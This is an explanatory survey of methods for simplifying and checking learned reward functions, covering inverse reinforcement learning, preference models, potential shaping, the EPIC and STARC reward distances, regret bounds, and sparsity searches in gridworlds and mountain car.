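# Sparse and simplified explanations of learned reward functions, from gridworlds to language models

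## What a learned reward function is and what it means to simplify it

A reward function scores what an AI system does, with higher numbers for what its designers want more of. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by trial and error, the reward function defines the task. Training pushes the system towards whatever behaviour earns the highest total reward. Programmers write some reward functions by hand and fit others, called learned reward functions, to data from people. A learned reward function is often a neural network, and nobody can tell what it rewards by reading its thousands or millions of internal numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for forms short enough to read, such as a table that is mostly zeros, a weighted sum of a few measurements, a small decision tree or a page of code, on tasks from toy mazes to chatbots. How far a reader can rely on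 the short form depends on what was shortened, and on whether there was a longer reward function to begin with.

### States, actions and rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains the basic terms using a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *transition* is the change to a new temperature that follows, and the thermostat does not control how fast it happens. The *reward* is +1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise".

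Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all rewards in an episode. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the room starts at 65°F, the temperature moves one degree per step in either direction, and γ is 0.9. The policy above gets no reward for the first three steps and a reward of 1 on every step after that, so its return over ten steps is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … + 0.9⁹, or about 3.8. Leaving the heater off gives a return of 0.

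The thermostat's reward fits on one line because its designer could state the goal in one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is unclear how to write a reward in terms of a robot's sensor readings. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) uses the example of driving, where it is hard to say exactly how a driver trades one consideration off against another. For tasks like these, researchers learn the reward from people.

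### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed *inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the algorithm only has to find the weights. For a car, the features might be speed, distance to the car ahead and position in the lane. Most algorithms, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), alternate between two coupled steps. In outline, one step finds the behaviour that the current weights favour, and the other adjusts the weights to bring that behaviour closer to the expert's demonstrated behaviour.

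An expert's behaviour never determines a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed choosing the reward that best separates the expert's policy from worse ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem more exactly. With demonstrations from a single environment, the reward's weights can change in some directions without affecting the expert's behaviour, and more data from that environment cannot determine the weights along those directions. Some of these directions involve states that no policy can reach. If a room's heater cannot warm it above 80°F, for example, demonstrations there give no evidence about the reward at 95°F. Other directions come from potential shaping,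 which changes a reward's numbers without changing which policies are best. Demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity.

When many rewards favour the same behaviour, it is hard to learn which one is right, but the shortest may be a fair stand-in for the rest when explaining a reward.

Comparisons suit tasks that people can judge but cannot perform, such as moving a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. An answer took three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a neural network to these answers while a policy, trained on the network's latest output, supplied fresh clips. To turn scores into predicted choices they used the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are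 the summed rewards of clips A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points is used to predict who wins. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies, and a learned reward's raw values mean little on their own.

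Chatbot developers use the same formula. A person compares two responses to a prompt, and a *reward model*, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, learns to score the preferred response higher. Lambert points out that this setup has little of the thermostat's structure. There is typically no chain of states, the score covers a whole response at once, and developers usually drop the discount.

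### Why read the reward and not only watch the policy

The obvious way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, objected that a bad result may mean either that the reward is wrong or that training failed to find a good policy for a sound reward. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, add that training takes a lot of computation, and that a policy's success in one environment is weak evidence about the next. The latter matters because people learn a reward, instead of copying the expert's actions, in large part because they hope to use it in new environments.

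Michaud and colleagues also argue, more positively, that goals tend to be simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. In an example they borrow from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a visitor being driven to the airport by a local friend cannot predict a single turn but still knows where the car will end up. Ng and Russell similarly described the reward in 2000 as often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior", a phrase quoted in the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Michaud and colleagues expect this gap in complexity to widen, because the complexity of what people want should stay roughly constant while the systems pursuing it become more capable. They still expect human goals to be too complicated to write down by hand.

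Later evidence supports part of this. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why language models usually perform better when developers first train a reward model than when they train the policy directly on the same comparisons. Among the explanations they examined, they found most support for the idea that the reward is easier to learn than the policy on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. But they also observe that reward models are commonly at least as complex as the policies they train. A simple goal can therefore be encoded in a very large network, and its simplicity doesn't help a human reader until someone extracts the goal.

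Michaud and colleagues tried to extract the learned rule with *saliency maps*, a general-purpose tool that marks how strongly a network's output responds to changes in each part of its input. Their first test was a small maze, drawn as an 11 × 11 grey image, with a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal block and 0 otherwise. They trained a network directly on the true reward's values, which should be easier than learning from noisy human data. Computing the true reward requires both the image before a move, which shows where the goal is, and the image after it. The map showed that the network depended almost entirely on the image after the move, so the researchers guessed that it had learned a different rule: 0 if a goal block is visible, 1 if none is. They confirmed this with hand-made images. The output was close to 1 when the goal block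 was deleted, and close to 0 when there were two goal blocks and the agent stood on one.

Saliency maps helped expose a wrong rule, but they were much worse at showing whether the error mattered. A policy trained on the faulty reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a maze with two goals where the faulty reward's values were far off. The researchers note that it would fail badly if the maze contained an object that deleted the goals. In the Atari game Seaquest, the map highlighted the score display. Erasing the display made the learned reward much noisier, yet a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, 58% of the 934 earned by a policy trained on the true reward. With the display in place, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 712 points, only 41% of the 1,746 earned with the true reward.

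Such maps treat every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by a thousand has no effect on the best policy, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can redirect it completely, even if those rewards differ only slightly. Michaud and colleagues concluded that rewards need their own explanation methods. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a reward through contrasting cases. For example, a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, and the user infers that swerving lowers the reward. Simplification leaves the user less to infer because it provides a complete reward function to read.

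### Output, feature and rule sparsity

*Output sparsity* means that the reward is zero on almost all transitions, so a reader has only the few exceptions to study. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses output sparsity as its definition of a simple reward because listing rewards for a few transitions takes less space than listing them for all.

*Feature sparsity* means the reward depends on only a few measured quantities, for example, when most weights in a weighted sum are zero. The reward may still take a different value at every step.

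*Rule sparsity* means a few if-then rules or lines of code define the whole reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes decision trees and finite state machines (diagrams of a few named stages connected by arrows) among the readable forms researchers have tried.

Even the thermostat's reward can have some of these properties without the others. It uses one feature and one rule, but its outputs are not sparse for a competent policy, which keeps the room in the target band and receives +1 at nearly every step. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives 0 inside the band and −1 outside. If all episodes have the same length, this doesn't change the ranking of policies, but the competent policy now receives almost nothing but zeros. Over all the temperatures a room could have, however, the original reward is sparser, because most of them lie outside the band. Output sparsity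 therefore depends on which transitions one counts. Even within one paper, Jenner and Gleave used all possible transitions in their small mazes and sampled transitions in a task with continuous motion. They also caution that sparse outputs are sufficient but not necessary for readability. A reward with one nonzero value in one region of the world and another elsewhere has no zeros but is easy to understand. For language models, where one score covers a whole response, output sparsity has no obvious counterpart.

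Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, sparse reward is usually a problem. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long maze may wander for thousands of episodes before it first reaches the reward, and until then it has nothing to learn from. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists interpretability, which sparseness helps, and informativeness, which speeds up learning, as separate aims. It also lists *invariance*, the requirement that a redesigned reward should not change which policies are best. Interpretability and informativeness are in tension, but this matters less when the simplified reward exists only for people to read, because the agent can go on training with the original. However, Jenner and Gleave note that two rewards with the same best policy can differ in how easily an algorithm finds it, so the policy that training produces may not match what a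 reader would expect from the simplified reward.

### Simple by design or simplified afterwards

Some methods learn the reward in a readable form from the start. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write candidate reward functions as code, and keep improving the ones that best account for an expert's demonstrations. The code is itself the learned reward, so it can't misrepresent a separate reward network. One can still check whether it matches the demonstrations, or the true reward if the experimenter knows it.

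Other methods start from a reward function that has already been learned, typically a network, and produce a simpler version. Jenner and Gleave search for a simpler reward among those provably equivalent to the original. Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos had earlier fitted decision trees to a given reward, but these trees are usually not equivalent to it. Michaud and colleagues distrusted that approach because the simpler model may leave out faults in the original.

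Their own maze shows how this could happen. On the transitions used for training, "0 if a goal block is visible, 1 if none is" and "1 if the agent covers the goal" give the same rewards. A simplification checked only on those transitions could produce the second rule, which the designers intended, and lead readers to believe that a faulty learned reward was correct. A faithful simplification, meaning one that agrees with the original reward, must also reproduce the original's mistakes, and ways of measuring faithfulness differ in which mistakes they catch. A reward that is simple by design avoids this problem, but the restriction to a short form may have kept it from capturing what people wanted.

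### More variables, more features, or raw inputs

Claims that a method works in "higher dimensions" can mean different things, one of which is that the task has more *state variables*. The thermostat has one. CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, has four: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. The simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues have dozens of degrees of freedom. Extra variables make a task harder, but they need not make its reward formula longer. A common CartPole reward is 1 for each step on which the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright, which uses only two of the four variables. The true rewards in the robot tasks were also fairly simple formulas, built from distances, positions and velocities.

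Another is the number of *candidate features*, the quantities a designer offers the learner to choose from. A long list makes accidental fits more likely. Michaud and colleagues describe a car whose dashboard shows a light whenever the driver brakes, so a learner comes to reward braking when the light is on. A reward built on that light could be very sparse and still be wrong. A short list is more likely to omit something important, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that features "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about".

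The hardest case is *raw input* whose individual values mean nothing to a reader. An Atari reward network in the experiments of Michaud and colleagues received four stacked images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values. Knowing that the reward depends on only three of those pixels would not help a reader, because a ball or a submarine is a patch of many pixels that moves around the screen. The 11 × 11 maze image stays readable even though it has 121 values, thirty times as many as CartPole, because each pixel is one square of the maze. Text is more like the Atari screen, since what a word adds to a response depends on the words around it, and the numbers inside a language model have no labels. Researchers therefore have to construct meaningful features before they can pick out the few that matter. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal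 activity as a handful of active features from a large dictionary.

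## How to test whether a simplified reward is still the same reward

Training depends on how a reward ranks policies, so a useful test of a simplified reward checks whether it ranks them the same way as the original. The numerical difference between the two rewards doesn't measure this. Rescaling, as noted earlier, can change every number without changing the best policy. Conversely, multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two copies that differ by almost nothing at any step, yet the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) reject plain numerical distance for this reason in *STARC*.

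### Changes that leave the ranking alone

The best-known harmless change is *potential shaping*. It uses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. If an action a takes the agent from state s to state s', the shaped reward is

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

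Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. In an endless episode, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the last potential term. In a finite episode, the convention is to give final states a potential of zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy does not affect the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

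For the thermostat, let Φ be minus the number of degrees between the room and 70°F, with γ at 0.9. A room warming up from 65°F originally earns 0 in each of its first three steps, and with shaping it earns 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2. Although the rewards differ at each step, over an unlimited run shaping adds exactly 5 to the return of any policy that starts at 65°F, whether it heats the room or not. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that for any other kind of addition, there is some reward and some environment in which none of the old best policies is still optimal.

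Multiplying a reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking, because it multiplies every return by that number. Chatbots are a partial exception because their training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the scale of the reward then matters. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

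More changes are harmless if the environment's *dynamics*, the probabilities of each next state, stay fixed. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogue these changes, including *S'-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible next states after an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a faulty switch leaves a room lit or dark with equal probability. A reward of 4 for a lit room and 0 for a dark one ranks policies exactly as a reward of 2 for either does. Impossible transitions can have any reward. Skalse and Abate later proved that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive rescaling and S'-redistribution.

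These extra freedoms can help shorten a reward, but they are valid only in one environment. If an electrician changes the switch so that it always leaves the room dark, the first reward gives 0 and the second still gives 2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old ones, a reward that is correct only up to S'-redistribution may have any average value. Potential shaping does not have this problem, which is why Jenner and Gleave chose it when they searched for the sparsest equivalent of a learned reward.

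A still looser standard preserves only the best policy, not the whole ranking. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A above C and C above B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

### Cups and a vase

We can compare the tests using a kitchen robot whose original reward is the number of cups it cleans, minus 20 if a vase breaks. In the recorded data, the robot is equally likely to clean any number of cups from 0 to 10, and a vase breaks in 1 of 1,000 cases, whatever the robot does. The simplified reward leaves out the vase penalty.

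The simplest test is the correlation between the two rewards on the recorded data. The cups contribute 10 to the variance, and the vase contributes 20² × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.4. The correlation is therefore √(10 / 10.4), or about 0.98, which most people would call excellent.

Suppose the robot moves to a kitchen where it can clean nine cups safely but can reach a tenth only by knocking over a vase. Under the original reward, nine cups are worth 9, and ten cups with a broken vase are worth 10 − 20 = −10. The simplified reward ranks ten cups above nine, so its best policy breaks a vase every time to clean one more cup. That policy's *regret*, the original reward lost by optimising the simplified one, is 9 − (−10) = 19. Under the original reward, the best outcome in this kitchen is worth 9 and the worst −20, so the regret is about two thirds of the 29-point range.

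Correlation weights each mistake by how often it occurs in the data, but optimisation changes that frequency. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a text generator with three possible outputs. One output has a probability of only 2%, and its high reward comes mainly from a spurious component. Reward and true acceptability correlate positively across the generator's ordinary output, but optimisation makes the rare output more likely.

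Shaping can also make the correlation between equivalent rewards misleadingly low. Gleave and colleagues tried correlating the returns of whole episodes instead, which cancels the effect of shaping if all episodes start in the same state. When starting states varied, this method put two equivalent rewards for a point moving along a line 0.56 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Agreement on preferences

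Another test is to compare outcomes in pairs and count how often both rewards rank the same one higher. This is the main way developers evaluate chatbot reward models, usually with human choices in place of the original reward. The cups reward scores even higher on this test than on correlation. It reverses a preference only when exactly one of the two outcomes has a broken vase and that outcome also has more cups, which happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs. But the test counts an error worth 20 the same as an error worth 1.

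A simplified reward can rank every pair of outcomes the same way as the original and still favor different actions when their outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the original reward values three outcomes at 0, 4 and 10. A coin flip between the worst and the best is worth 5 on average, so it beats a certain 4. If the simplified reward values the best outcome at 6 instead, the ranking of the three outcomes stays the same, but the coin flip is now worth 3 and loses. Skalse and colleagues find that Bradley-Terry choice probabilities, which reflect the gap between two scores, contain more information than error-free choices, so comparing gaps is a stricter test than comparing winners. For language models, researchers can also rewrite a response to change one property and check whether the two rewards' scores change in the same direction.

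The choice of pairs also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that standard benchmarks can mislead when their responses differ from those produced by the policy being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) develops versions of the agreement score that weight each wrong ranking by its expected harm to training. These usually predicted a language model's final performance better than plain agreement did, though the correlation could still be weak.

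### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC, to remove shaping before computing a correlation. It replaces each reward r with a standard form:

C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + E[γr(s', A, S') − r(s, A, S') − γr(S, A, S')]

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the tester chooses, and E is the average over those draws. Suppose shaping raises the potential of s by 1. The first term falls by 1 and the term −r(s, A, S') rises by 1. If shaping raises the potential of s' by 1, the first term rises by γ and the term γr(s', A, S') falls by γ. The last term removes a leftover constant. All shaped versions of a reward therefore have the same standard form, and the distance between two rewards is

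D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between their standard forms. Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at about 0.71 and opposite ones at 1.

In a 3 × 3 gridworld, Gleave and colleagues compared a reward for following a path with one that penalises falling off a cliff. Both have the same best policy if every move succeeds, so training a policy under those conditions would reveal no difference. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, and they lead to different behaviour when the floor is slippery and the agent has to keep away from the edge.

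The correlation still has to be computed over a set of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the *coverage distribution*, and the distance depends on which transitions are chosen. The kitchen is a single decision with no later steps, so there is no shaping to remove beyond a constant. The cups reward is about 0.10 from the original on the recorded data, but 0.59 from it on data in which half the cases include a broken vase. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this weakness. It matches the true reward in a maze except at one remote spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. On transitions from random exploration, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any of the four learned rewards they tested. But a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. The distance rose to 0.40 when they mixed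 random and expert behaviour so that the data included the remote spot.

EPIC does come with a guarantee. The regret is at most

16 K ‖r‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖r‖ measures the size of the original reward, and K is how many times more often an optimal policy visits a transition than the coverage distribution does, at worst. Ten cups with a broken vase make up 1 in 11,000 of the recorded cases, and the new policy produces that outcome every time, so K is 11,000. The bound then comes to thousands of times more than 30, the largest loss possible under this reward. It is correct, but it gives no reassurance.

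The standard form also needs rewards for transitions that may never happen, because it pairs states at random. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, calculate that a 10 × 10 gridworld has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent moving one square at a time can experience fewer than 400 of them, so a learned reward's outputs for the rest are guesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) had already raised this objection and proposed a variant, DARD, that relies on more realistic transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues found DARD still too sensitive to missing data and added further correction terms.

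### STARC

STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances that removes S'-redistribution as well as shaping. One version takes any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and estimates V(s), the return that this policy can expect from each state. It then replaces the reward with

c(r)(s, a) = E[r(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

where S' follows the environment's actual dynamics. V acts as a potential, and averaging over S' removes any redistribution. Dividing by the overall size of the result removes scale, after which an ordinary distance is enough. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically.

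In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on regret. Suppose the simplified reward ranks policy B at least as high as policy A. Regret is the original return lost by switching from A to B, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. It is at most a constant times the STARC distance, and for some such pair of policies it is at least another constant times that distance. Worst-case regret is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC distance gives neither bound for this definition of regret, partly because its own regret bound depends on the size of the reward, which can be huge even in an environment where all policies earn nearly the same return.

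In the kitchen with the awkward tenth cup, the robot can choose among 21 outcomes: 0 to 9 cups with the vase intact, or 0 to 10 with it broken. STARC with Euclidean distance puts the two rewards 1.25 apart on a scale from 0 to 2. It doesn't use the recorded data, so it doesn't matter how rarely vases broke there. In the original kitchen, the STARC distance is 0 because breakages are accidents that no action can influence. On average they take 0.02 off every option, which leaves the ranking unchanged. That result is correct for the original kitchen, but it doesn't show whether the rewards agree in another one. Skalse and colleagues advise computing the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used, which a tester may not know in advance.

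They also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the comparable STARC distance. Estimation is harder in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 when it should have been 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated one, so the order was right, but a tester who had only the 0.90 would have thought the shaped copy was a different reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that computing V can take nearly as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

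### Retraining a policy

The most direct test is to train a new policy on the simplified reward and score its behaviour with the original. This measures regret rather than bounding it. The earlier objections to judging a reward by its trained policy still apply, including that a good score covers only the environment tested. For example, a robot trained on cups alone has zero regret in the original kitchen.

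A learned reward can also be poor even when the policy trained alongside it performs well. Gleave and colleagues tested two rewards learned by an adversarial method that trains a policy and a reward together. In the maze, these policies scored about −5, close to the −5.2 earned with the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the learned rewards scored −27 and −31. The learned rewards were adequate on the transitions that the original policies took and poor elsewhere. Both rewards had also been far from the true reward as measured by EPIC.

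The distance between two rewards does not always predict how well they train a policy, however. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured the EPIC distance between rewards written by language models and the standard rewards of 14 simulated robot tasks. For all the methods, the distance was roughly 0.2 to 0.45, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for random rewards. Within a task, though, closeness to the standard reward did not predict how well the trained policy performed, with overall rank correlations of −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other. The researchers measured distance on transitions from competent policies, which largely missed the states a policy visits early in training. A reward can also help training without resembling the standard one. Shang and colleagues prove that some reward errors speed up learning. If a policy is likely to get stuck on a mediocre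 output, scoring that output too low can push it towards a better one. Good performance from a policy trained on a simplified reward is therefore weak evidence that the simplified reward is faithful.

### When a small error allows a large regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* how far the average error on a data set can be from the regret. Their theorems compare a learned reward with the true one, but they hold for any two rewards, including a simplified reward and its original. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. The error is the average absolute difference between the two rewards on the data, divided by the range of the true reward. For the cups reward, this is 0.001 × 20 / 30, less than a tenth of one percent.

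They show that if the data gives every state-action pair a nonzero probability, a small enough error in the reward rules out any given level of regret. But the required error can be extremely small when some actions are rare. A fixed error ε may not rule out high regret. If some policy has a regret of at least L, and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data, then there is a reward with an error of at most ε under which that policy is optimal.

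The proof constructs a learned reward that matches the true reward everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, where it gives the maximum reward. Those pairs make up less than ε of the data and no single error exceeds the full range, so the average error stays below ε. The bad policy now earns the maximum at every step, so no policy can beat it. If an environment has more than 1/ε bad policies that visit entirely separate pairs, at least one of them must visit pairs that make up less than ε of any given data set, so no data set is safe at that level of error. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as chatbot training does.

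The theorem shows that such a reward exists, not that a learning algorithm or a person simplifying a reward will produce it. Several papers give conditions under which a small error does limit the harm. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the reward error on the new policy's outputs in terms of the training error and a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from the training data. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, provided the data covers the relevant features well. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that this shortfall shrinks faster when people's preferences are clear-cut, since a small error in the scores then rarely changes which option scores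 higher. These results don't help with the cups reward, because its error is concentrated on the outcome that the data barely covers.

Shang and colleagues come closer to disputing the result's practical importance. Fluri and colleagues consider a policy that fully optimises the faulty reward, whereas real training starts from a particular policy and runs for a limited time. In a simplified model of language model training, Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards for initially improbable outputs hardly affect the outcome. A robot that almost never breaks vases might thus never discover that breaking one increases its reward. But the proof requires the initial probability to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time, so the protection weakens quickly as training continues.

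Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when developers remove one unwanted feature, such as a preference for long answers, from a reward model. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful edit from one that shifts the problem to another feature or lowers the true reward, even if the tester knows the true reward. In their experiment, a length penalty shortened a small language model's answers as intended, but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. None of 30 published methods for removing such biases came with the evidence needed to rule out these failures. Dropping a feature to make a reward readable is a similar edit, so a high score on a fixed test set is no better evidence that the simplification worked.

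They propose testing the newly trained policy's behaviour while tracking several features at once. This suits simplification well because the original reward is still available to score any new behaviour, whereas the true reward is usually unknown. In the kitchen example, a tester would train a policy to maximise cups alone, then score its behaviour with the original reward. If breaking a vase gains a cup in the test kitchen, the tester would find a broken vase in every case.

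## Rewriting gridworld and mountain car rewards into sparser equivalents

Jenner and Gleave simplify a learned reward by searching among rewards that rank all policies exactly as it does and picking the one that should be easiest to read. Because every candidate preserves this ranking, the result needs no test of faithfulness. They tried the method on small gridworlds and on mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

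### The class, the cost and the search

The method requires choosing an *equivalence class* of rewards that count as the same, and a *cost* J that measures how hard a reward is to read. The simplified reward is the member of the class with the lowest cost.

Jenner and Gleave used potential shaping to define the class of equivalent rewards. Every candidate r' is the learned reward plus γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so the search is over potentials Φ. In a gridworld, Φ is a table with one number per square. In mountain car, it is a small neural network, or a linear function where that is enough. They left rescaling out of the class because their plots can show rewards at any scale.

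The natural cost would be the number of non-zero rewards. But a count changes in jumps, and the search uses gradient descent, which needs a slope to follow. Learned rewards are also noisy, so few of their values could ever be exactly zero. Jenner and Gleave therefore used two softer measures of sparsity:

J = E|r'|  or  J = E[log(1 + |r'|)]

where E is the average over a chosen set of transitions. The first is the *L1 cost*. The logarithmic cost grows more slowly for large rewards, so it tolerates a few of them. One reward of 2 and two rewards of 1 have the same L1 total, but their logarithmic totals are 1.10 and 1.39.

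They also tried a *smoothness cost*, which applies the same two functions to the change in reward from one step to the next. If the reward varies slowly, a reader can follow its trend without checking every step.

The search samples transitions, looks up their original rewards, adds the shaping terms and adjusts Φ. Under the L1 cost, if the total for a transition is positive, the update raises Φ(s) and lowers Φ(s'), which moves the total towards zero. If the total is negative, the update does the opposite. The search uses only the original reward's outputs, so that reward can be a table, a network or any other program. A poorly fitted Φ makes the new reward cluttered, but it is still equivalent to the original.

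Sparse rewards are not the only readable ones, so Jenner and Gleave suggest running the search with several cost functions and letting the user choose among the results.

### An example with three states

Suppose an agent starts in state A, where it can stay or move to B. In B it can stay or move to G, which ends the episode. The move from B to G earns 1, everything else earns 0, and γ is 0.9. With Φ(G) = 0, the four shaped rewards are:

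- staying in A: −0.1Φ(A)
- A to B: 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A)
- staying in B: −0.1Φ(B)
- B to G: 1 − Φ(B)

The table compares three choices of potential, giving each transition equal weight and showing totals instead of averages.

| Potential | Stay in A | A to B | Stay in B | B to G | Non-zero rewards | L1 cost | Log cost | L1 smoothness cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 2 |
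| Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 1.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0 |

The first row is the original reward, given for reaching G. The second penalizes delay, and the third subtracts a fixed amount at every step until the end. All three favour going straight to G, and a person could understand any of them.

The penalty on dawdling has the lowest L1 cost, at 0.19, because its two non-zero values are small. The original reward is the only one in its class with a single non-zero value, but that value is large enough to give it the highest L1 cost in the table. A search that minimises the L1 cost will therefore not always find the reward with the fewest non-zero values.

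The logarithmic cost gives the same answer here only because the rewards are small. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes no policy's rank, but it makes the original's logarithmic cost (4.62) lower than that of the penalty on dawdling (4.70). Rescaling never changes which reward has the lowest L1 cost.

Minimizing the squared rewards would help a reader even less. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that each class contains exactly one reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares. This standard representative is useful for measuring distances between rewards, but in the three-state example its values are about −0.088, 0.009, −0.098 and 0.018. None of the four is zero because tiny rewards add almost nothing to a sum of squares.

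### Gridworlds with hand-made shaping

Jenner and Gleave began with 10 × 10 gridworlds because one picture can show the whole reward function. In each square, a circle's colour shows the reward for staying, and four triangles show the rewards for leaving in each direction. They weighted all possible transitions equally when computing the cost.

They wrote two true rewards. *Goal* is 1 on a single square in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. *Path* encourages the agent to follow a diagonal route to the goal, so it is not sparse. They then obscured each reward with potential shaping. For *Goal*, the potentials were the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal, the negative of that number, and random values.

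The search recovered a reward close to the original Goal from all three shaped versions, and it left the unshaped version largely unchanged. It also recovered a reward similar to the original Path. That reward had a fairly high L1 cost, but its shaped versions had higher costs. Minimizing the sparsity cost can thus recover a simple pattern even when the simplest member of the class has many non-zero values. The choice between L1 and logarithmic costs made very little difference.

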